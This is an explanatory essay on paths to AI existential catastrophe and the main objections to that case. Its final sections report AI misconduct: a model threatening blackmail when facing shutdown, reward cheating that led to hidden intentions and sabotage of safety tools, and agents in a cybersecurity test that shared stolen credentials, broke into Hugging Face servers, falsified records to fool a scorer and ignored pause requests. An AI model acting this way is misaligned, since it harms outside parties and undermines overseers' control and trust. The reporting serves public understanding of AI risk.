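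More accurate technology may not make such an error less likely. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years and officers act on one false alarm in a hundred. On average, they make one disastrous mistake every thousand years. A new AI system halves the number of false alarms, but the officers come to rely on it and act on one in ten. They now make a disastrous mistake every two hundred years. If the same system also gave officers more time and they stayed just as sceptical, the risk would halve instead. Nobody has the data to say which case is more realistic, because there are few if any examples of AI-supported decisions in a nuclear crisis.

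Fear of a rival's AI programme could also lead to war. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to survive a first strike and retaliate. A government might fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or disable its command network, leaving it permanently defenceless. Sabotaging or bombing the rival's data centres could then look safer than waiting, and the rival might strike back. Even an unfounded fear could lead to this. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, outsiders have great difficulty verifying what a state's AI can do, so in a crisis beliefs about it may matter more than its real performance. If leaders expect slow progress that others can copy, the competition may look more like an ordinary technological rivalry.

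Diplomats and foreign-policy institutes have also discussed this route. *Existential Risks* (2026), by the Indian think tank Strategic Foresight Group, says that AI could trigger a nuclear war if the software that advises commanders malfunctions or someone uses it maliciously. It also mentions AI enabling weapons of mass destruction and AI going out of control, the danger discussed in the previous section. *New Existential Risks to Human Civilization*, by Greminger, Matas and colleagues, is part of a joint initiative with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. It calls for the UN Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, to hold talks on reducing strategic risks, and warns that great-power rivalry could otherwise lead to an accident that ends human civilisation.

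Even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so here too the most likely outcome is a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. The existential danger is permanent collapse. It is also unclear how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war, which has existed since the 1940s. Governments can keep people in charge of launching weapons, as the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 they should, but the person making the final decision could still act on a machine's mistaken warning.

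### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with why governments and markets serve people as well as they do. People can vote, strike and choose what to buy. Institutions also need workers to produce goods, taxpayers to fund the state, soldiers and officials to carry out its orders, and most citizens to obey the law voluntarily. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police. People easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because no society has ever been without it.

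AI could end the dependence of companies and the state on people through a series of ordinary decisions. Companies replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, and competitors that keep their staff lose business. Wages shrink from the roughly 60 per cent of American output they have made up for over a century, and the state comes to rely on taxes on AI profits. It then has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people. People could lose their influence this way even if every AI system does what its owner wants, so solving misalignment in individual systems would not prevent it.

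Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would leave people dependent on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. Citizens would need the state to treat them well just as they lost the means to make it do so. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. A country that held back on AI to protect its citizens would risk falling behind countries that did not.

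Rising incomes could hide people's loss of influence. If an economy grew tenfold while the share going to people fell from 60 to 12 per cent, their income would double, but AI-run businesses and the projects they chose would absorb most of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. This route usually ends in a permanent loss of human influence, and in the extreme case it could end in extinction. The damage is recoverable if voters reverse course while they still can.

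*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. These trends may be incompatible. Chip factories and data centres need political stability and customers who can pay, and mass unemployment could cause a slump or a revolt that stopped the process early. The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because its institutions were already strong. But Norway still needs its people to work, so its example is only limited reassurance about an economy that doesn't need workers.

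The argument is most convincing about the direction of the pressure and less so about permanence, which requires every major country to pass the point of no return before any of them finds a workable alternative.

### Concentration of power

Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to intend harm, but a government, a company or a small group could also use AI to take power deliberately. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army can stand aside while others overthrow a government that has antagonised it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both checks. Surveillance systems could find opponents before they organised, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. A ruler with these tools would have little to fear from a strike, a mutiny or an uprising.

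A company that tried to dominate a government would probably start with a technical lead. If its AI greatly sped up the company's research, the company might pull far ahead of its competitors and gain abilities in hacking, weapons design or intelligence gathering that few governments could match. It could then use those abilities to try to take control, or a government could seize the company and use the technology itself.

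Progress on alignment could make this danger worse, because a would-be tyrant needs AI that obeys reliably. A system that refused clearly illegal orders would help against both this danger and a takeover by disobedient AI, though someone would have to decide what it should refuse.

Most people would probably survive such a regime, so the existential danger is that everyone outside the ruling group would permanently lose influence. Extinction would require rulers who wanted it or did not care. Earlier tyrannies have fallen to foreign armies, economic failure and quarrels over succession, and humanity could recover from a tyranny in one country if it too eventually fell. To be existential, a tyranny would have to cover the world and outlast all of these threats. The main doubt is therefore whether anyone could gain a large enough lead in AI. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months,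 several powers will have similar systems, and none may be able to dominate the rest. A nuclear-armed rival could also resist a state with much better AI.

### Which routes security officials already recognise

Governments already have offices, treaties and specialists for biological weapons and nuclear escalation, so officials in these fields can treat AI as something that makes a familiar threat worse, without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. The British security service, MI5, set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Ken McCallum, raised the biological danger in his annual threat update in October, but said that the outcome he feared had not occurred. Diplomats can also discuss the biological danger in a UN working group on strengthening the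 Biological Weapons Convention, which is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026.

The other two routes, gradual disempowerment and concentration of power, are harder to assign to a part of government. The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard national security formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. A threat normally means someone with the intent and ability to do harm. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such actor, only employers, consumers and ministries making choices that each seem reasonable, so it falls to economic and constitutional policy. Concentration of power fits the work of security services when the danger is a foreign state seeking dominance, but fits badly when the danger is at home, because those services answer to the government they would have to warn about.

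Officials are therefore best prepared for the two routes most likely to end in a catastrophe humanity could recover from. No office is clearly responsible for the two that lead more directly to a permanent loss of influence.

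## What are the main objections to the argument as a whole?

Several well-known objections to the case for existential risk do not dispute its individual premises, such as that AI agents are improving and that training sometimes gives them the wrong goals. Some critics argue that the world changes too slowly for such a catastrophe, or that people would step in. Others object to how much attention the danger receives or to the motives of those who warn about it, and these objections could be justified even if the danger is real.

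### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures.

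"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products and reorganising work around them. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors barely affected productivity statistics, because factories had to change their whole layout to benefit. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Even popular tools can have small effects at first. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

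Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people lose control only if very capable systems also gain a great deal of power. Writers who fear superintelligence usually expect capability to bring power, so they concentrate on giving systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from gaining that power. They say a company can limit a system's access to what its task requires, install automatic cut-offs, and use simpler, more reliable AI to monitor it. They expect companies to want these controls because badly controlled AI is bad for business. For example, the cautious driverless-car company Waymo leads its market, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

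Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject the one about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson roughly does so. He calls the original 2025 essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI, but he is much more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), concedes that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. The original essay also leaves out military AI. Slow adoption is therefore little reassurance about a biological attack or a nuclear crisis. It also doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment, which could still leave people powerless after decades, although voters would have longer to change course.

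A more serious difficulty for the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly is that the companies building AI are also its fastest adopters. They don't need approval from a hospital or regulator to use it in their own research, and it already writes most of their code. A dangerous system could have wide access inside a laboratory long before the rest of the economy had adapted to earlier models. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of imminent superintelligence, disputes both that claim and the claim that control is enough without alignment.

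Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted somewhat on self-improving AI. In the 2025 guide they wrote that researchers were nowhere near building it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway because the main obstacles lie outside the system. In a keynote the following July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He defended the framework "unless and until" a break with the past occurs, for instance through self-improvement. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were starting a research organisation, partly to measure progress towards self-improvement (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor still claim that social change will be slow, but now on the condition that no such break occurs, and their opponents expect AI companies to cause one.

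Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, and there is now some evidence against the second. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not clearly refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, a point Narayanan and Kapoor had already made about an earlier test.

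For policy, they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They think bans on releasing dangerous models would be brittle, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They would rather governments screened orders for synthetic DNA and helped hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software, which is useful wherever an attack comes from. These measures can stop a disaster from growing, but they have to work before it becomes existential, because nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe.

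Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The normal-technology thesis is most convincing about the pace of change in the wider economy, where the technical advances of 2026 do little to weaken it. It is much less convincing about what may happen inside a few companies.

### Whether self-improvement could run away

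David Thorstad, who also questioned the argument about power-seeking, is a more direct critic of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then keep accelerating until machines were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

Nick Bostrom's model of the process is a simple fraction:

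Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of good design effort going into the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further gain. Once AI does its own design work, the effort grows with its intelligence. If each gain keeps requiring the same effort, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom supposes that gains become easier as intelligence rises. In his model, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. But if gains become harder in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort only offsets the extra difficulty, and intelligence grows no faster than linearly.

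Thorstad finds that progress usually gets harder over time. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, though Bostrom had cited it as a sign that constant effort can produce exponential progress. Drug research has also become less productive, with a billion dollars producing more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance.

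Fast growth also tends to stop. A well-known model from 1960 extended the trend in world population and projected an infinite number of people in 2026.

A single bottleneck can be enough to slow AI self-improvement. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job is only ten times faster. This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion, but it is less reassuring about the danger, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI research into a year. Moore's law continued for decades while research productivity fell, because the industry kept adding people and money. Companies can copy an AI researcher much faster than universities can train a human one, but they can't copy the computing power that experiments need. Thorstad's historical cases don't show whether the supply of researchers or of computing power would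 matter more, because humans did the research in all of them.

The case for existential risk doesn't have to assume an intelligence explosion, and Carlsmith's version doesn't. Thorstad welcomes this but thinks it makes the case harder to prove. If progress is slower, rivals and regulators have time to respond. If the systems are less powerful, proponents have to explain how hacking, money and persuasion could permanently disempower humanity. A more distant danger is also easier to leave to a later, better-informed generation. This last point is much weaker now that companies are using AI to help build its successors, but the other two are still serious difficulties.

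The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport takes a harder line in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, and that AI companies invoke self-improvement to avoid explaining how they would do it. But AI does a growing share of the research at those companies and has solved famous open problems in mathematics, which makes self-improvement difficult to dismiss so completely. However, a computer can check a mathematical proof, and much of science can't be checked that way. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading AI agents.

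The advances of 2026 have undermined the older objection that AI cannot do research at all. They do not refute Thorstad's main point, because a few years of rapid progress cannot show that growth will continue through a thousandfold increase.

### Whether people would notice and step in

Swoboda and colleagues describe a family of objections about checkpoints, the points at which people could still stop a disaster. They include in it the psychologist Steven Pinker's reply to the fear of an all-powerful, malevolent computer, "don't build one". In 2023, Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep them alive until machines ran the entire economy. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was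 warning of existential risk, though mainly from misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could get round them in ways Carlsmith also describes, such as hacking and copying itself. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great damage. They find the earliest checkpoint, the decision not to build such a system, more convincing, but it would require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. New abilities often surprise developers, who still understand little about how their models work. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory took part.

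The criticism of the later checkpoints is partly true by definition. If a system is better than people at nearly everything, including deception and hacking, people will struggle to switch it off. Earlier systems may be much easier to stop, and their failures could give people the warning they need. How useful the checkpoints are depends on how many such warnings there are and whether anyone acts on them.

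Having many checkpoints also gives less protection if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a disaster. If they work independently, all five fail about three times in ten thousand. But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the system hides its intentions from everybody, so that nobody acts at any checkpoint. The overall risk is then at least 10 per cent, however many checkpoints there are.

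The prospects for agreement have improved a little since 2023. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) note in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all backed calls to slow AI down, though supporting a slowdown is much easier than stopping work while competitors continue.

A related argument is that the real problem is human weakness. AI becomes dangerous because people are careless, malicious or too ready to believe the hype, so society should work on those failings rather than spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues agree that ordinary caution would prevent many serious harms, but object that nobody has shown that society must choose between working on human failings and studying takeover. Someone may need to study the takeover scenarios to know which weaknesses matter most. The argument also risks becoming empty, because if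 every bad outcome counts as human weakness when traced back far enough, the advice to reduce human weakness rules nothing out. And people may be unable to overcome their limitations in time. Even leading experts disagree so sharply about the danger that some of them must be badly wrong.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

One objection is that discussing extinction takes up ministers' and regulators' limited time, leaving less for present harms such as biased hiring software and faked sexual images. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch made similar complaints. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords view that apocalyptic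 fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. More recently, Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the policy conversation that September.

Swoboda and colleagues break the complaint into four claims about the effects of existential-risk talk, and find little evidence for any of them. The first is that such talk attracts investment, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The second is that it lets technology executives dominate the debate, but executives in many industries dominate policy debates without mentioning extinction. The third is that it lets companies steer discussion towards the future, but Google's chief executive reacted quickly when the company's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures. The fourth is that it turns lawmakers towards hypothetical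 systems, but in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

These examples are suggestive, but a handful of cases from one or two years is too few to establish where attention goes. Swoboda and colleagues also admit there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing about loss of control. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so better evidence from other sources would be especially useful.

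Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the best available test of the effect on ordinary people, a set of three online experiments (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI threatening humanity, others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated different effects of AI.

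The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than existential ones throughout the third study. One result pointed towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. In the larger third study, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

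The experiments are good evidence that a person can worry about both things. They show much less about institutions, because a regulator with twenty staff has to divide a limited budget and someone reading five headlines does not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to follow budgets, staff and legislation over several years.

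The two sets of concerns also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI does today can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country where AI-generated falsehoods had destroyed trust in health officials would cope badly with an engineered pandemic. Measures against those falsehoods would address both sets of concerns, though other measures would address only one.

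Progress in AI has little bearing on the distraction objection, which concerns priorities. Even if talking about the existential danger does draw attention away from other problems, it does not follow that the danger is small.

### Whether the claim is untestable, or rests on tiny probabilities

Another objection, made in the title of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, is that no evidence could count against the argument. Believers take an AI system's misbehaviour as a sign that alignment is failing, say that a well-behaved system may be pretending, and explain the absence of disaster by saying that the systems are still too weak. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said that the claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

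Nobody could revise their opinion after observing human extinction, whether AI, nuclear war or an asteroid caused it. Researchers estimate such risks by studying the steps that would lead to extinction, and they can study many of the steps towards an AI catastrophe. Experiments can show whether training tends to produce unintended goals, whether overseers catch a system that researchers have trained to deceive them, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Carlsmith's estimate would fall if companies found it easy to build useful systems that reliably limited their own pursuit of power.

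The criticism still applies to anyone who treats every result as confirmation. People who believe in the danger should be able to name a result that would lower their estimate of it. This should be especially easy for those who claim near-certainty, because a theory that makes such confident predictions should be easy to test.

Sceptics' arguments can also be hard to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change a reader's view of their thesis, because it concerns the slow path from capability to social effects. They admit that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. Their forecasts about persuasion and geopolitics are valuable because others can check them.

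Another version of the complaint is that a campaigner could make almost any remote danger outweigh hunger or malaria by imagining a large enough future population. Suppose a project has a one-in-ten-billion chance of causing extinction. Among the eight billion people alive today, the expected loss is less than one life. If we also count ten thousand trillion people who might live in the future, it rises to a million lives. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward that he almost certainly won't deliver.

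Most people now making the case do not rely on chances this small. A 1 per cent risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 80 million people alive today, not counting future generations, and governments spend money preparing for much less likely disasters.

But the reply works only if the probability is at least about 1 per cent, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Someone who has looked at the argument and puts the chance at one in a billion can reasonably decline to give the risk priority. The disagreement is then about the probability, and imagining a bigger future doesn't resolve it. Progress in 2026 has made the most dismissive estimates harder to defend, at least where they assumed that capable AI agents were generations away, but it doesn't affect the objection to multiplying tiny chances by enormous numbers.

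### Whether the warnings are marketing

When a company says its product could end civilisation, it is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) describes technology leaders as prophets who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who promote AI and then warn of its dangers. Thorstad argued on his blog in 2024 that such warnings help companies look responsible and reduce the pressure on them over the harm they already cause.

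Companies might also hope for rules that hurt their rivals, a form of regulatory capture. A mandatory $10 million safety audit for every AI developer would be a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would put a start-up with $5 million out of business. Strict licensing could also remove competitors that give their models away.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that AI companies spread alarm to avoid regulation. They argue that this would be a risky strategy, and that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns with regulators. A company that wanted to spread alarm would have little reason to do that, but it might want to control who raises the alarm and how, which is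 close to what O'Sullivan describes.

Some people who give the warning have no commercial interest in AI. Wiener and Good were worried decades before there was an AI industry, and many academics with no stake in the companies signed the 2023 extinction statement. According to Sinha, one trigger for the alarm of September 2026 was the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon is unlikely to have resigned to promote Anthropic's products, though his resignation does not show that his forecast is right.

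Whether a safety law favours large companies depends on how legislators write it. California's SB 53 applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so it does not cover most small developers. A ban on releasing model weights, however, would favour companies that already keep their models private, because they would lose nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that any serious attempt to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would lead towards such restrictions. Legislators therefore have good reason to ask who would gain from a particular rule, even if they accept that the danger is real.

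The older charge that companies were simply exaggerating what AI could do has become much weaker as their systems have improved. Suspicion about motives is still reasonable, but it applies equally to reassurance, since a chief executive who says a model is safe enough to release also has a commercial interest. Samrat X and Sharma think that company leaders' warnings may well be self-serving and that ignoring the danger could still be catastrophic. Both can be true, which is a reason to give company statements less weight and to seek evidence that outsiders can check.

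## What does the behaviour of existing AI systems show?

Until 2026, most of the evidence that AI systems act against instructions came from experiments designed to provoke this behaviour. AI companies have since reported unplanned cases in which agents attacked real companies and interfered with real websites. An experiment can show how a system behaves under a particular pressure, but not how often that pressure arises in ordinary use. An unplanned case shows that the behaviour can occur without anyone trying to produce it, but investigators have to work out the cause afterwards.

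In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers might miss a dangerous ability before release. Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think it implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will behave and how people will use them, and tests of current models cannot resolve these questions.

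### Controlled experiments

In the best-known experiment, a blackmail test from 2025, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it read emails suggesting that it would soon be shut down. In one run it threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96 per cent of the scenarios tested, and similar behaviour in other companies' models. Those scenarios gave the model a strong reason to misbehave, so the figure does not show how often a model would do so in an ordinary office.

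In later research, Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also describes new experiments in which agents altered records, hid a code change or coached a person acting on their behalf. Better results on a well-known test may not carry over to situations that developers have not thought to test.

Another Anthropic experiment, from November 2025, gives more evidence of how such behaviour might arise. Researchers trained an experimental model on coding tasks used in the development of Claude, and it learned to cheat on them. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. Thorstad had objected that known cases of misgeneralised goals were mostly trivial. This case is less trivial because a narrow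 fault in training led to much wider misconduct, though in a research model rather than a commercial product.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious unplanned case arose from a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, which OpenAI restarted on 7 July 2026. Each agent in the evaluation has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. Tens of thousands of agents worked in parallel. OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

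Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that a model had solved.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them, and asked for help. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board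 by 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

The agents did not need to attack anyone. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood contractor, writes that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that gave them the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They spent the following days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

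On 10 July an OpenAI agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online and shared them. Other agents used these credentials, along with security flaws they had discovered, to enter the company's systems. According to a technical report by OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity on its network. By then, agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

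There had been earlier warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and a team at OpenAI saw some of the messages in late May, nearly eight weeks before the company traced the break-in to its own models. On 27 June, staff investigating another alert found agents using an improvised message board and advised that there was no need to stop the test. People noticed the messages, but the leaders responsible for the response did not understand what they meant, which bears on the objection that people would notice a dangerous system and step in.

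### What the agents were trying to do

METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal answers. The investigators used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work, and 66 in obtaining credentials or infrastructure they could share. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could be counted under several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

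Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One acknowledged this, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. Others set odd limits on what they would do. The agent that had found the stolen credentials, for example, vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

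The agents cooperated more closely than OpenAI had trained them to. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and shared their discoveries. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something. One of these was allowed to run an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath". But the agents also overwrote each other's work, misread evidence and ignored requests to pause.

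They also put much effort into falsifying the record of their own actions. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands that were not what they appeared to be, though all the cases METR found were small trials. The target was nearly always the automated scorer. Attempts to mislead people seem to have been rare and fairly weak, such as giving a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent description.

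That last finding is the least secure. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to review it. Sol is an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. The investigators had no access to the research model behind the other 95 per cent. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. Their agreement also excluded the questions that matter most for existential risk: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

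### OpenAI's explanation and California's lawsuit

OpenAI's account covers some of what METR could not examine. The company identifies four causes: agents cheating to earn reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded such conduct. In one exercise, an agent supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. This is good evidence for one part of the argument, that developers can reward the wrong thing without realising it.

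OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents to coincide, while its public statement calls it a "warning shot" for OpenAI and the world. In support of the first description, OpenAI says its models are over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

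That is a large improvement, but it may not make another incident 100 times less likely, because one agent can draw in hundreds of others. If 20,000 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a break-in, at least one almost certainly will. If each agent's chance falls a hundredfold, the chance that at least one starts a break-in is still about 18 per cent.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he says makes it a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026,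 *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that he has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about the incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition of loss of control, which the July incident does not meet because Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI stopped the tests. A diplomat who read both documents without noticing the difference might conclude that the event scientists were warning about in February had already happened dozens of times.

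### Incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI is right that its competitors have the same problem. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and have the motives behind the worst ones investigated.

Some of Anthropic's cases are mainly evidence of human error. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models affected real systems outside the test, but they were doing roughly what the test asked and had reason to think the environment was simulated.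 Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it found no case of a model breaking out of its own test environment to reach forbidden outside resources, though models had made use of configuration mistakes.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes cases that are harder to explain as confusion. In both tests and the company's internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

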